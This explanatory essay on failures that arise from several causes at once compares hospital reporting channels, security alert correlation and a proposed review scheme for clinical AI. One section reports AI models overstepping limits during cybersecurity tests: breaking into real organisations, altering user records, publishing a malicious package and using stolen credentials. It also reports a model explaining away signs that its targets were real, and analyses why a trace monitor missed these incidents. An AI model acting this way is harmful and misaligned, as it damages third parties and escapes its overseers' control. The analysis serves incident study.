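The hospital had a series of safeguards, but they were correlated to an extreme degree. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a book extract, explains that a pharmacist had to approve every doctor's order for a child before it could reach a nurse. After that approval, the robot and the barcode scanner only compared the tablets with the order. Both passed the wrong dose because it matched the order, and both would have passed any other wrong order for the same reason.

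Levitt's doubt was the only independent check left, but she had no convenient channel for raising it. She would have had to interrupt a busy colleague, while scanning the packet took a second and seemed to answer the question. In KevinMD's *The downsides of automating health care* (2015), a doctor who reviewed the published account praises the hospital for releasing it and notes that the hospital's own analysis found many faults in the system.

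### Simulated targets, real systems

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can break into computers. One common test is a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a piece of secret information on a fictional company's machines. In four such exercises during the first seven months of 2026, Claude models got into the systems of real organisations.

Anthropic told the models in its prompts that the exercise was a simulation and that they had no internet access, but they did have access. An outside firm, Irregular, had built the environments. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about it.

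The most detailed account is the assessment that Anthropic published in September. The four incidents went as follows:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the information on its assigned target, then came across a real company with almost the same name. It recognised that the company was real, assumed that the exercise included it, and downloaded and altered user records. Four separate runs made the same mistake.
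- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down on schedule. It looked elsewhere, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
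- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. After that it broke into an outside system, and over the whole run it tried to give up seven more times.

The Opus 4.6 incident is a particularly clear example of a combined failure. A closed connection would have prevented the harm, and a working command for giving up very probably would have too.

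Several channels had recorded parts of these events, but nobody had understood them. PyPI's security systems automatically removed the malicious package in less than an hour. At the company it attacked, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names that referred to capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI runs had left these accounts behind, which would make the company's own user list evidence of repeated intrusions. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

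Anthropic had the fullest evidence because it stores a trace of each run, which records the model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that for most evaluations the company only ran automated reviews on a sample of traces afterwards.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own traces on 23 July. It halted its cybersecurity tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The search covered 141,006 runs but missed a set of traces. The fourth incident, which dated from January, emerged in August while staff were gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million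 traces and found nothing else as serious.

| Fact | Who held it | Channel | When somebody joined it to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The connection was open | Nobody | Test configuration, network logs | 23–24 July 2026 |
| The prompt denied internet access | Anthropic | Test instructions | 23–24 July 2026 |
| Models were acting on real systems | Anthropic, unread | Traces | 23–24 July, and August for the fourth incident |
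| A malicious package had appeared | PyPI | Automatic removal | Late July 2026 |
| Strangers had opened user accounts | The company attacked | User records | After Anthropic's notice of 27 July |

Irregular may have been in a position like AECL's. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* refers to the outlet's earlier reporting of breaches at three AI labs that involved one vendor. A vendor with several customers can more easily notice that they share a problem. But AECL had heard about its accidents, while Anthropic says Irregular did not know about the open connection until the July search.

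Linking the public records would take more than matching dates. The AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5* page dates the PyPI case to 30 July 2026, the day of Anthropic's announcement. The package had been uploaded and removed before then, so anyone searching PyPI's removals for that date would miss it.

### Running the accident again

In July Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in how the model itself tended to behave. In September it revised that judgment and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. The open connection was still a cause, but Anthropic added biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Like the London case, the incidents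 were only partly recorded at first.

Anthropic obtained the new evidence by restarting a model from a chosen moment in the trace, changing one fact, and counting the outcomes over many reruns, a method that hospital investigators do not have.

Researchers added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. When told bluntly that the server was live on the public internet, it never used that route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated alternative. For Opus 4.7, proof that its target was a long-established business barely changed the share of reruns in which it continued, from 69% to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the share to 23%,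 and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero.

These results suggest different fixes. Opus 4.7 needed to be clear about permission, while Mythos 5 continued despite evidence that should have made it stop and check. A form that classed both incidents as "misconfigured environment" would have hidden this difference.

Anthropic also tested whether one of its existing monitors, an AI system that reads traces after the event, would have caught the incidents. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as a simulation. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. It would have caught the research model's incident only because that model wrote down that it had caused harm, and it flagged none of the actions by themselves. Monitoring only the reasoning or only the actions would therefore have missed one of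 the two incidents.

The findings call for caution because Anthropic was investigating itself, it relied heavily on AI graders to classify the reruns, and a rerun that starts halfway through carries over whatever the model had already done. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected two details, including the number of neighbouring systems the research model had entered, which was one, not several. However, the September verdict was harsher on the company's own models than the July one, and Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation.

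### A standing review for clinical AI

Few hospitals could run an investigation like that for every AI error, but hospitals already learn from individual cases at morbidity and mortality conferences, where surgeons review deaths and complications to find out what to change, without assigning blame. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes a version for AI tools that would cover near misses as well as harms.

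The review begins when some other channel, such as a staff report or an audit, turns up a case. A clinician fills in twelve fields:

- the case title, the source of the report and the setting;
- the AI tool, the user's role and the clinical context;
- the input, the output and what a safe output would have been;
- the observed failure, the potential harm and the supporting literature.

An investigator then adds up to ten more, including the software version and settings, the tool's approved and actual uses, the origin of its data, and whether existing monitoring should have caught the problem. If the logs are missing, the review still goes ahead and records their absence as a weakness that may need fixing. This rule is sensible because the worst-documented tools would otherwise escape review.

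A panel classifies the case in four parts. The trigger is the condition that exposed the weakness, the mechanism is how the tool or the workflow around it produced the risk, the clinical pathway is the effect on care, and the corrective action is the repair, with a named person responsible for it.

In one of the paper's examples, a woman with rheumatoid arthritis asks a new doctor to renew her methotrexate. Such patients normally take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill. Her old records don't give the frequency, but her bottle is labelled for daily use, and the AI tool recommends renewing it at a daily dose. The trigger is the incomplete record together with the wrong label. The mechanism is that the tool relies on the label and does not detect a well-known hazard. The clinical pathway is a dangerous recommendation that a doctor might accept. The corrective actions include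 an automatic check on how often methotrexate is prescribed and a pharmacist's review of high-risk refills.

The scheme handles this case well because it separates the bad label from the bad recommendation and gives each a repair. It would do less well with the London summariser. Mui and colleagues write that the intake should capture the action taken, but none of the twelve fields covers what the clinician did with the output, and none of the investigator's ten covers interruptions or workload. A reviewer could add those details in free text, but people filling in forms tend to answer only the questions they are given.

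Two reviewers tested the classification on five cases and agreed on all four parts of each, making 20 agreements out of 20. Their initials match those of two of the paper's authors, Sanjay Basu and Paulius Mui. Even if the 20 judgements were independent, the true agreement rate could be as low as 86%, which would still produce a perfect score about 5% of the time. If the reviewers always agree on either all four parts of a case or none, there are only five independent judgements, and the rate could be as low as 55%. The categories are free-text descriptions, and the paper does not explain how much two descriptions could differ and still count as agreement.

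A more serious limitation is that the cases were illustrations. The outputs came from AI models working under fixed instructions, and no clinician acted on them. The test therefore included no tired reviewer or lost correction, and could not show whether the scheme separates technical from human faults when both are present. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the scheme prospectively. They also expect it to favour near misses in which a clinician recognised AI's involvement, which leaves out those where nobody did.

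### What one accident cannot tell

A single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen. The first overdose showed that AECL's assurances were wrong, however many treatments had been safe. Single cases are much weaker evidence about what usually causes harm, because investigators choose them by their outcome. Perrow criticized accident research in general for this, and the dismissed warnings in San Francisco show how choosing cases this way can mislead.

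Suppose that clinicians in a hospital dismiss 10,000 dose warnings a month and that one of those warnings correctly predicted an overdose. An investigator who starts from the overdose will always find a dismissed warning, even though only one dismissal in 10,000 came before an overdose. A manager needs the one-in-10,000 rate to predict what would happen if the hospital forced clinicians to stop and respond to every warning. They would stop unnecessarily 9,999 times a month, and would probably become quicker at getting past the screen.

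Hindsight similarly distorts how people are judged. Levitt had a patient with an unusual disease, an order that a pharmacist had approved, and a scanner reading that matched it, so half a cup of tablets was a less obvious mistake to Levitt than it is to a reader who knows the outcome. Nobody has counted the nurses who had similar doubts, gave the dose, and were right to.

Anthropic's researchers faced the same difficulty, because they knew that the internet was real when they judged how Mythos 5 had read the evidence. They partly avoided it by showing fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence by itself. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems, while the original had clearly said so at only about 1% of its actions. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers asked the copies whether the evidence looked real and nobody had asked the original. Still,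 it tests what the evidence could support without relying on people who know the outcome.

The denominator, meaning the number of occasions on which the failure could have happened, is the hardest figure to supply. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs probably never combined an open connection with a target that the model could not reach. When Anthropic simulated exercises that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs. That rate is probably too high for ordinary use, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour and the setting was in fact simulated. The two rates measure different risks, and nobody could have calculated either from four incident reports.

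A single good outcome, such as the research model's decision to stop, can also mislead. In July Anthropic cited that decision as grounds for "cautious optimism", while noting that three isolated cases proved little. When researchers later restarted the model from that moment and let it take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further stretch of ten actions, it would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. If the chances were strongly correlated, it might have gone on indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth. A hospital cannot rerun a night shift, so to find out how often its safeguards fail, it has to review the records of patients for whom nobody reported anything wrong.

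## Comparisons of reporting channels in hospitals

Researchers have done such reviews in many countries, and some have then checked the hospital's own reporting channels for each harm. Staff reports and complaints usually each capture a few per cent of the harms. Two channels also rarely record the same harm, which limits what a hospital can gain by linking them.

### Eighteen events out of 498

The most complete comparison is *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported...* (Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues, 2011), which used 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Each hospital provided the records of 200 patients who went home in 2004 and up to 200 who died there that year. Nurses searched the records for 18 triggers, such as an unplanned return to the operating theatre. When they found one, two doctors independently judged whether care had injured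 the patient. The doctors identified 498 adverse events.

The hospitals then supplied details of the 10,668 reports they had received that year through four channels. The researchers had to discard 1,236 because they were anonymous, concerned no particular patient or described an event from 2003. That left 9,432 reports, made up of 5,592 staff incident reports, 3,384 informal complaints, 186 formal complaints and 270 legal claims. Nobody can link an anonymous report to a patient's record, although anonymity may encourage people to report.

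The researchers matched the reports to the records first by patient and then by event. They found 422 reports about patients in the sample, including 83 about patients who had suffered an adverse event. For privacy reasons they could not read most of the reports, so they sent questionnaires to the officials who ran each channel, who returned all 422. They accepted a match if the report plausibly described the adverse event or something related to it. Even by this generous standard, only 23 reports matched, covering 18 of the 498 events (3.6%).

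The other 60 reports about injured patients concerned something else. For example, a family might have complained about how a doctor spoke to them without mentioning a wrong dose. Software that linked records by patient number alone would therefore have been wrong about most of these reports.

Staff had reported 10 of the 18 events and patients or their relatives had reported 9, with one event reported by both. Another 480 harms appeared in none of the four channels. A perfect system for linking staff reports to complaints and claims would have connected reports of only one event, so these hospitals had much more to gain from finding unrecorded harms than from linking the recorded ones.

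Patients and relatives filed fewer reports than staff, but theirs were more likely to describe an adverse event. Among reports about sampled patients, 11 of the 69 from patients and relatives matched an adverse event, compared with 12 of the 353 from staff. The events that staff reported were more preventable, averaging 4.6 on a six-point scale, against 2.4 for those that patients reported. A hospital that relies only on staff reports may therefore overestimate the share of its harms that it could prevent.

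The 3.6% somewhat understates what the hospitals knew. Some complaints about 2004 would have arrived after the study period. Doctors also discussed complications at morbidity and mortality conferences, and some hospitals recorded these only on notepads. But other studies have produced similar figures. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues cite a British study (Sari et al., 2007) in which routine reports caught about 5% of the harmful incidents at one hospital, and a New Zealand study in which 0.4% of adverse events led to a complaint. A 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, cited in *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool*, put the figure for voluntary reports at about 4%.

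### Who reports, and what they report

A channel's contents depend heavily on who uses it. *Integrating incident data from five reporting systems to assess patient safety* (2010), by Levtzion-Korach and colleagues, compares five channels at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. The researchers sorted the incidents from every channel into the same 23 categories. According to CRICO's 2010 summary of the paper, the data covered 22 months, except for the malpractice claims, which covered 1996 to 2006.

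Staff incident reports drew attention to mistaken identification, especially mislabelled specimens. Communication problems were common in patients' complaints and malpractice claims, although the largest category of claims concerned clinical judgement. Executive walk rounds, in which senior managers visit wards and ask about hazards, revealed problems with equipment and supplies. Doctors filed half of the reports to the fifth channel, the hospital's risk management department, but only 2.5% of the incident reports, which came mainly from nurses.

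Nurses don't file most of the incident reports at every hospital. *Incident Reporting System in an Italian University Hospital* found that doctors filed 86% of 200 incident forms at a university hospital in Bari. A safety team that compares two hospitals' reports may therefore be comparing what doctors report with what nurses report.

*A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals* (de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues, 2012) measured how much reporting channels differed at a Dutch academic hospital. It classified 736 staff reports and 235 complaints from 2007, along with 44 avoidable adverse events that a committee had found by reviewing the charts of the 744 patients who died in 2008. It then compared the channels using a similarity index, which is 1 if two channels divide their contents among the categories in the same proportions and 0 if they share no category. The index was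 0.32 between staff reports and complaints, and 0.31 between staff reports and the chart review.

Diagnosis accounted for 0.8% of the items in staff reports, 9.7% in complaints and 16% in the charts. The researchers suggest that doctors may not discover a wrong diagnosis for a long time, or may see no point in reporting one they know about. Rude or inconsiderate behaviour made up 22% of the items in complaints and 0.3% in staff reports. This difference is less surprising, since few people report their own rudeness.

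These two studies compare categories rather than individual events, so their results could mean that the channels contain different events or that they contain the same events under different headings. A mislabelled specimen that led to a wrong diagnosis could be recorded as an identification mistake in a nurse's report and as an error of judgement in a claim three years later. A commentary published alongside the Boston study, summarised in AHRQ PSNet's *The elephant of patient safety* (2018), reviews 18 sources of safety data. Its title alludes to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant, which fits the second explanation.

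De Feijter's team could not tell which explanation was right, because the reports were anonymous. The 14-hospital study could distinguish between them. It found only one event that both staff and patients had reported, which favours the first explanation. In those hospitals, at least, staff and patients were mostly describing different events.

### American hospitals in 2008 and 2018

The Office of Inspector General of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice checked whether hospitals' incident reporting systems captured harms to patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly serves people over 65. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (Levinson, 2012) describes the first study. Reviewers searched the records of patients discharged in October 2008 for harms, and hospitals then said whether their systems had captured each one. The systems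 had captured 40 of the 293 harms (about 14%), including only 2 of the 18 that ended in death or permanent disability.

Hospital administrators thought 62% of all the events went unreported because staff probably did not consider them reportable. Common reasons were that nobody had made a visible error or that the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% went unreported even though staff usually reported events of those types. Staff reported every fall but only 1 of 17 catheter-related harms. A fall happens at one moment, usually with an obvious cause, while a catheter infection develops over days and several shifts. Some administrators worried that this difference in reporting drew money towards preventing falls. A combined failure whose two faults happen in different departments on different days is probably more like a catheter infection than a fall.

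Information on a quarter of the events was recorded but was not accessible to the staff who monitored patient safety and could change policy.

The second attempt covered patients discharged in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) reported that hospitals missed 49% of harms, compared with 86% in the 2012 report. In a companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, Maxwell (2025) wrote that the decrease "suggests improvement".

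The 2012 figure covers only incident reporting systems, while the 2025 figure also includes other kinds of surveillance. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that record reviews had flagged 54% of the captured harms and real-time patient monitoring 40%. Staff may therefore report no more than they used to. Hospitals missed at least 49% of harms, and investigators could not establish whether the hospital had captured another 16%, so the true share missed could be as high as 65%.

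Hospitals find more harm when they search for it than when they wait for reports. The Betsy Lehman Center drew a similar conclusion in 2025, when it proposed that Massachusetts hospitals try software that searches electronic records for harms in near real time.

Staff gave much the same reasons for missed events as before. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, they had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's illness. Recording such events was not standard practice for 16% (18% according to Fierce Healthcare). Staff said only 8% were events their systems should have caught. Encouraging more diligence would therefore do little, because staff had never seen most of the events as something to report.

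Few captured events led to any change. Hospitals had captured 94 of the 266 harms they gave answers about. Of the 48 captured harms with enough information to follow up, hospitals had investigated 17 and changed something after 11. This matters for combined failures because the second cause usually comes to light only after somebody investigates.

Hospitals reported few of the harms to outside bodies either. Maxwell found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured harms, and that they had reported 5. One they did not report was a death after a five-day delay in operating on a patient's dying bowel. Hospitals voluntarily reported another 7, so 12 of the 266 harms reached an outside body. The investigators' count excludes confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

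| Comparison | Channel | Harms traced | Captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues, 2004 | Staff reports | 498 | 10 (2.0%) |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues, 2004 | Complaints and claims | 498 | 9 (1.8%) |
| Levinson, October 2008 | Incident reporting systems | 293 | 40 (14%) |
| Maxwell, October 2018 | Incident reporting and other surveillance | 266 | 94 (35%) |

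The higher American rate doesn't show that American staff report more than Dutch staff. Many of the American hospitals counted infection-tracking systems among their incident reporting systems. They also judged for themselves whether they had captured an event, whereas the researchers made that judgement in the Dutch study.

### Estimating what nobody reported

Record review is slow and expensive, so it would be useful to estimate the number of missed events from the reports alone. One way to do this is capture-recapture, a method for counting wild animals. Suppose someone catches 100 fish in a pond, tags them and puts them back. If 5 of the 50 fish in a later catch have tags, the 100 tagged fish are probably about a tenth of all the fish, so the pond holds about 1,000.

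Two lists of events can take the place of the two catches. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ events and share m of them, the estimated total is

N = n₁n₂ / m

In *Use of the Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Frequency of Community- and Hospital-Acquired Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injuries in French Databases*, French researchers applied the method to two sources, a group of patients whose cases they had assessed and the national database of suspected drug reactions. They estimated that the patient group included 75% of the kidney injuries caused by drugs and the national database only 6.1%.

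Applied to the Dutch hospitals, with 10 events from staff, 9 from patients and 1 from both, the formula gives an estimate of 10 × 9 / 1 = 90 events. A common correction for small samples, (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, lowers the estimate to 54, but the record reviewers had found 498 events.

(The count of 9 needs a note, because Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues also write that patients reported 14 adverse events. Nine fits the total, since 10 + 9 − 1 = 18. The 14 probably counts an event once for each channel it went through, because patients took one event to two channels and two events to three.)

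Part of the shortfall could be luck. If staff and patients had each reported at random from the 498 events, the chance of at least one shared event would have been about one in six, which is not especially unlikely. One shared event more or less would also have changed the result greatly. The simple estimate would have been 45 with two shared events and infinite with none. Having no shared events is possible in practice. *Mix of methods is needed to identify adverse events in general practice* (Wetzels, Wolters and colleagues, 2008) used five methods to find 68 events in the work of five Dutch doctors, and no two methods found the same event. The small-sample correction keeps the estimate finite, but with lists as short as those from staff and patients, the corrected estimate could not have exceeded 109 whatever the overlap.

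A more serious problem is that the method assumes every event is equally likely to get onto a list, and that being on one list doesn't affect an event's chance of being on the other. Suppose 90 of the 498 events were conspicuous, and the other 408 were complications that neither group reported because staff thought them normal and patients took them for part of their illness. If staff reported one in nine of the conspicuous events and patients one in ten, the lists would contain 10 and 9 events and share 1, on average. From those numbers, the formula would estimate a total of 90 events, omitting the other 408. Multiplying the miss rates of two reviewers who get tired at the same time is the same error, because it treats their misses as independent.

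Lists can also overlap too little. If nurses report mislabelled specimens and patients report rudeness, few events will appear on both lists, and the estimate of total events will be too high. A hospital that knows only the overlap can't tell whether its estimate is too high or too low.

### An Italian study that found almost nothing missing

By contrast, Vetrugno, Foti and colleagues (2022), in *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting*, estimated that the Gemelli hospital in Rome had practically no adverse events that were still unreported.

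The researchers used the chain-ladder method, which insurers use to set aside money for claims that have not arrived yet. If half of all claims usually arrive within a year of the event, an insurer that has received 30 by then will expect 30 more. The researchers applied the method to incident reports from 2020 and 2021. Staff had filed 99% of these within a week, so the method predicted almost no further reports.

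A chain-ladder estimate that few reports are missing is good evidence that reports arrive quickly, but not that staff report everything. The method extrapolates from past delays, so it can predict late reports but can't detect events that staff never report. If staff reported one event in twenty, always within a week, the estimate of missing reports would still be zero.

The same paper gives examples of what was missing. The hospital learned of some harmful falls in the emergency department in 2021 only from claims four months later. Claims also revealed bowel perforations during keyhole surgery, which surgeons regarded as a known complication and had not reported. In two more cases, surgeons had left objects inside patients, and the hospital found out three and five years later.

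These delays make records hard to link. If the hospital had searched for matching records a month after each fall, it would have found no claims.

The study also found no significant correlation (0.31) between the quarterly numbers of claims and incident reports. This is weak evidence that the channels are unrelated, because with only eight quarters of data the correlation would have had to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The pandemic also disrupted the hospital's work throughout the study period.

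### Whether record review is a fair yardstick

Some doctors think record reviewers count too much as harm. A critic in RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* cites a patient who inhaled food from a feeding tube and developed pneumonia. The Inspector General's reviewers counted this as harm, but the critic says the staff did everything right and that such tubes sometimes cause pneumonia anyway.

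The objection has some force. Maxwell notes that reviewers judged 43% of the harms in the 2018 sample to be preventable. If that share held for the 266 harms that hospitals responded about, roughly 114 were preventable. If all 94 captured harms were among them, hospitals caught about four-fifths of the preventable harms. That second assumption is extreme, but it shows how much a capture rate depends on which harms reviewers count.

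Reviewers can also miss adverse events. *Is detection of adverse events affected by record review methodology?* compared two teams that used different methods to review the same 350 admissions at a Swedish hospital. Together the teams found 160 adverse events, and resolving the differences between their findings required a further stage of review.

A more important weakness for combined failures is that reviewers count an injury as an adverse event only if they can connect it to care. *Connecting perspectives on quality and safety* (De Vos, Hamming and colleagues, 2018) points out that reviewers will therefore tend to miss harms that arise from a combination of events, or from a connection nobody yet knows about. The usual standard of comparison is therefore likely to be least reliable for these harms.

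These studies show that channels differ and that each misses most harms, but none sorted the missed harms by the number or kind of their causes. A rash that staff didn't report, for example, may have been an ordinary side effect not caused by any fault. The studies therefore don't show whether combined failures are more or less common among the missed harms than among the reported ones.

### What linking records revealed in Leiden

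De Vos and colleagues came closest to testing what linking reporting channels adds. They linked staff reports, adverse events and complaints for all 26,383 surgical admissions at a Dutch academic hospital from 2008 to 2014. Staff reports, mostly from nurses, described things that had gone wrong in a patient's care, whether or not the patient was harmed. For adverse events, doctors separately recorded every undesired outcome in the patient's electronic record, without having to give its cause.

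That second channel is an exception to the low capture rates elsewhere. An earlier study put its underestimate of the yearly rate of adverse events at only 1.8% compared with record review. Doctors seem to report far more when a form doesn't ask them to decide whether care was to blame. The drawback is that their entries contain a medical term and a severity score but don't explain how the harm happened.

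Staff had reported an incident in 1,599 admissions, and doctors had reported an adverse event in 4,838. Both were reported in 730 admissions, compared with about 293 expected if the two were unrelated. Sicker patients who stay longer have more opportunities for both, which probably explains part of the excess, but the link remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, surgery and general health before the operation.

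The researchers then read the 730 cases and judged that in 248 of them (34%), an incident and an adverse event were clinically related. The incident often came first, but in over 40% of these cases it followed the adverse event. For example, a patient who becomes delirious after an operation may pull out a drip. An investigator who assumes that incidents always come first would mistake the incident for the cause. The staff reports also mentioned 36 adverse events that doctors had not recorded.

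Each pair links a problem in care to a harm, but that problem may be the only fault behind the harm, so the pairs are not necessarily combined failures. The study does show how two incomplete records can complement each other, with the circumstances in the nurse's report and the injury in the doctor's entry.

Linking the records was laborious. About a tenth of the incident reports lacked the patient identifier or date needed for a match, and others had misspelled identifiers. The hospital kept its complaints in ring binders, and the researchers could link only 33 complaints to an admission. A doctor then had to read every possible pair of matched records. In two-thirds of the admissions with both an incident report and a recorded adverse event, the incident and the adverse event had no apparent connection.

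## Separate alerts and shared reports in cybersecurity

Companies that defend computer networks use software for much of the work that a doctor in Leiden did by hand, because their sensors raise more alerts than anyone could read. Their records nearly always include a time and the name or address of a machine, which makes them easier to match than hospital reports. Linkage should therefore work well in cybersecurity if it works well in any field.

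### From sensors to analysts

Many large organisations have a security operations centre (SOC), a team that watches for intruders. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 SOC workers, interviewed 21 at seven centres, and found that the centres worked in much the same way. Sensors, such as antivirus programs and network traffic monitors, raise an alert when something matches a suspicious pattern. A central program collects the alerts, along with ordinary logs and background facts such as which machines have known weaknesses. When the combination fits a rule, the program raises an alarm, and an analyst decides whether it indicates an attack.

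Nearly half of those surveyed received fewer than 5,000 alerts a day, but some large companies received more than 100,000 and had fewer than 20 analysts. If the analysts had tried to read them all, each would have had less than six seconds per alert in an eight-hour shift.

People write the rules, so each rule describes a combination somebody has already thought of. The program therefore finds familiar attacks quickly but is poor at finding the unexpected interactions that worried Perrow.

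### Matching alerts

Security engineers call the grouping of alerts "alert correlation". It has four steps:

1. **Normalise.** One sensor identifies a laptop by name and another by network address, and their clocks may use different time zones. The software translates every alert into common fields for the machine, account, time and type of event.
2. **Remove duplicates.** If a sensor detects the same file 400 times in an hour, the software keeps one entry with a count of 400.
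3. **Match.** The software groups entries that share a machine or an account and fall within a chosen period, such as a day.
4. **Assemble.** It arranges each group in the order of a typical attack. One common template is the "kill chain", which staff at the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. The US Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) explains that an attacker must complete every step, from researching the victim to taking the data, while a defender needs to stop only one.

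Suppose a suspicious email arrives on a machine, a new program appears there an hour later, and a large transfer goes to an unknown server that night. Each event would be easy to dismiss on its own, but together they look like a theft.

Matching alerts from different sensors can greatly reduce the number of machines an analyst has to check. Suppose a company has 10,000 machines and two sensors, each of which raises a false alarm on 1% of the machines every day. An intruder on one machine sets off both sensors. An analyst who checked every machine with an alert would check about 200. If the false alarms are independent, only about one harmless machine (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01) will have both alerts, so requiring both leaves about two machines to check, including the one with the intruder.

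Suppose that half of each sensor's false alarms come from a software update that reached the same 50 machines. The rule then flags about 51 machines, and the analyst has to find the intruder among them. False alarms with a common cause weaken matching, just as a double check is weaker when both reviewers get tired at the same time.

An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unfamiliar network traffic. The analyst's team asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but didn't know what it was either. The traffic came from a new security tool that nobody had told the analysts about. A record of network changes, linked to the alerts, would have explained the alarm.

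Requiring alerts from two sensors also means missing more attacks. If each sensor independently detects 80% of intrusions, both will detect only 64% of them.

Users have mixed opinions of these programs. Six of the 21 interviewees praised the software for connecting events from different systems, and six complained that they still had to filter out false alarms themselves. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded from the interviews, without testing it, that analysts were usually better than the software at connecting the patterns.

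### Alarms that are correct but useless

The "99%" in the paper's title comes from a lead analyst who said that 99% of the team's alarms were false positives and that "we still have to look at them". In most of these cases, the sensors had worked correctly. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the sensor had correctly detected something the organisation had good reason to allow. For instance, many companies knowingly run old versions of Java, and a sensor that looks for old versions will report every one.

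One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. In database language, "drop table" is a command to delete data, so every sale set off an alarm for an attack. The analysts could not turn the alarm off because a real attacker might use the same words.

False alarms and benign triggers need different fixes. A better sensor would reduce false alarms, but analysts can identify a benign trigger only if they know the business, and that knowledge is often in somebody else's records. For example, some analysts who monitored government networks could not see the network diagrams, which were classified.

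The definition of a false positive may also explain a disagreement in the research, because counting only the sensors' mistakes makes the problem look smaller than counting every wasted investigation. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that managers and analysts held conflicting views of their centres' problems. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, the interviewees in that study did not consider false positives a significant issue. In the later survey, 14 of 20 people agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. Both studies relied on what people said about their work, so neither measures how much attention declines as useless alarms increase.

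Analysts at outside companies that monitor networks told Alahmadi's team that they reported anything suspicious to customers because they feared fines or looking incompetent. This protects the monitoring company but adds to the customer's alarm fatigue.

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) tests analysts' judgement more directly. In this field study, 12 employees of a working security operations centre reviewed real alarms from their own systems. They classified 83% correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. The 83% is hard to interpret without knowing the proportion of real attacks, since someone who called every alarm false would score the same if five in six were false. The poor explanations matter more for combined failures, because when an analyst wrongly closes an alarm, the explanation may be the only evidence of the analyst's part in the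 failure.

AI triage, in which a model ranks or closes alarms before a person sees them, could relieve analysts of much of this work. One difficulty, described in *Too Much to Trust?* (2025), is that analysts want to know why the system reached its judgement but only have time for explanations they can absorb quickly. Closing alarms automatically can also hide real attacks. Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alarms, 100 of them real, and a model closes 95% of the false ones and 5% of the real ones. Analysts are left with 590 alarms, of which 95, or 16%, are real, instead of 1%. They have a much better reason to pay attention, but they never see the five real alarms that the model closed. If analysts used to miss 20 of the 100 attacks and now miss 5 of the 95, the total missed falls from 20 to 10. If they used to miss only three, the total rises, because the model alone closes five.

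### Target, 2013

In November 2013, attackers entered the network of the American retailer Target with a password stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that had remote access for billing and project management. They put malware on the tills to copy customers' card details. The Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the breach from press reports and published analyses before Target finished its own investigation, so some details are uncertain.

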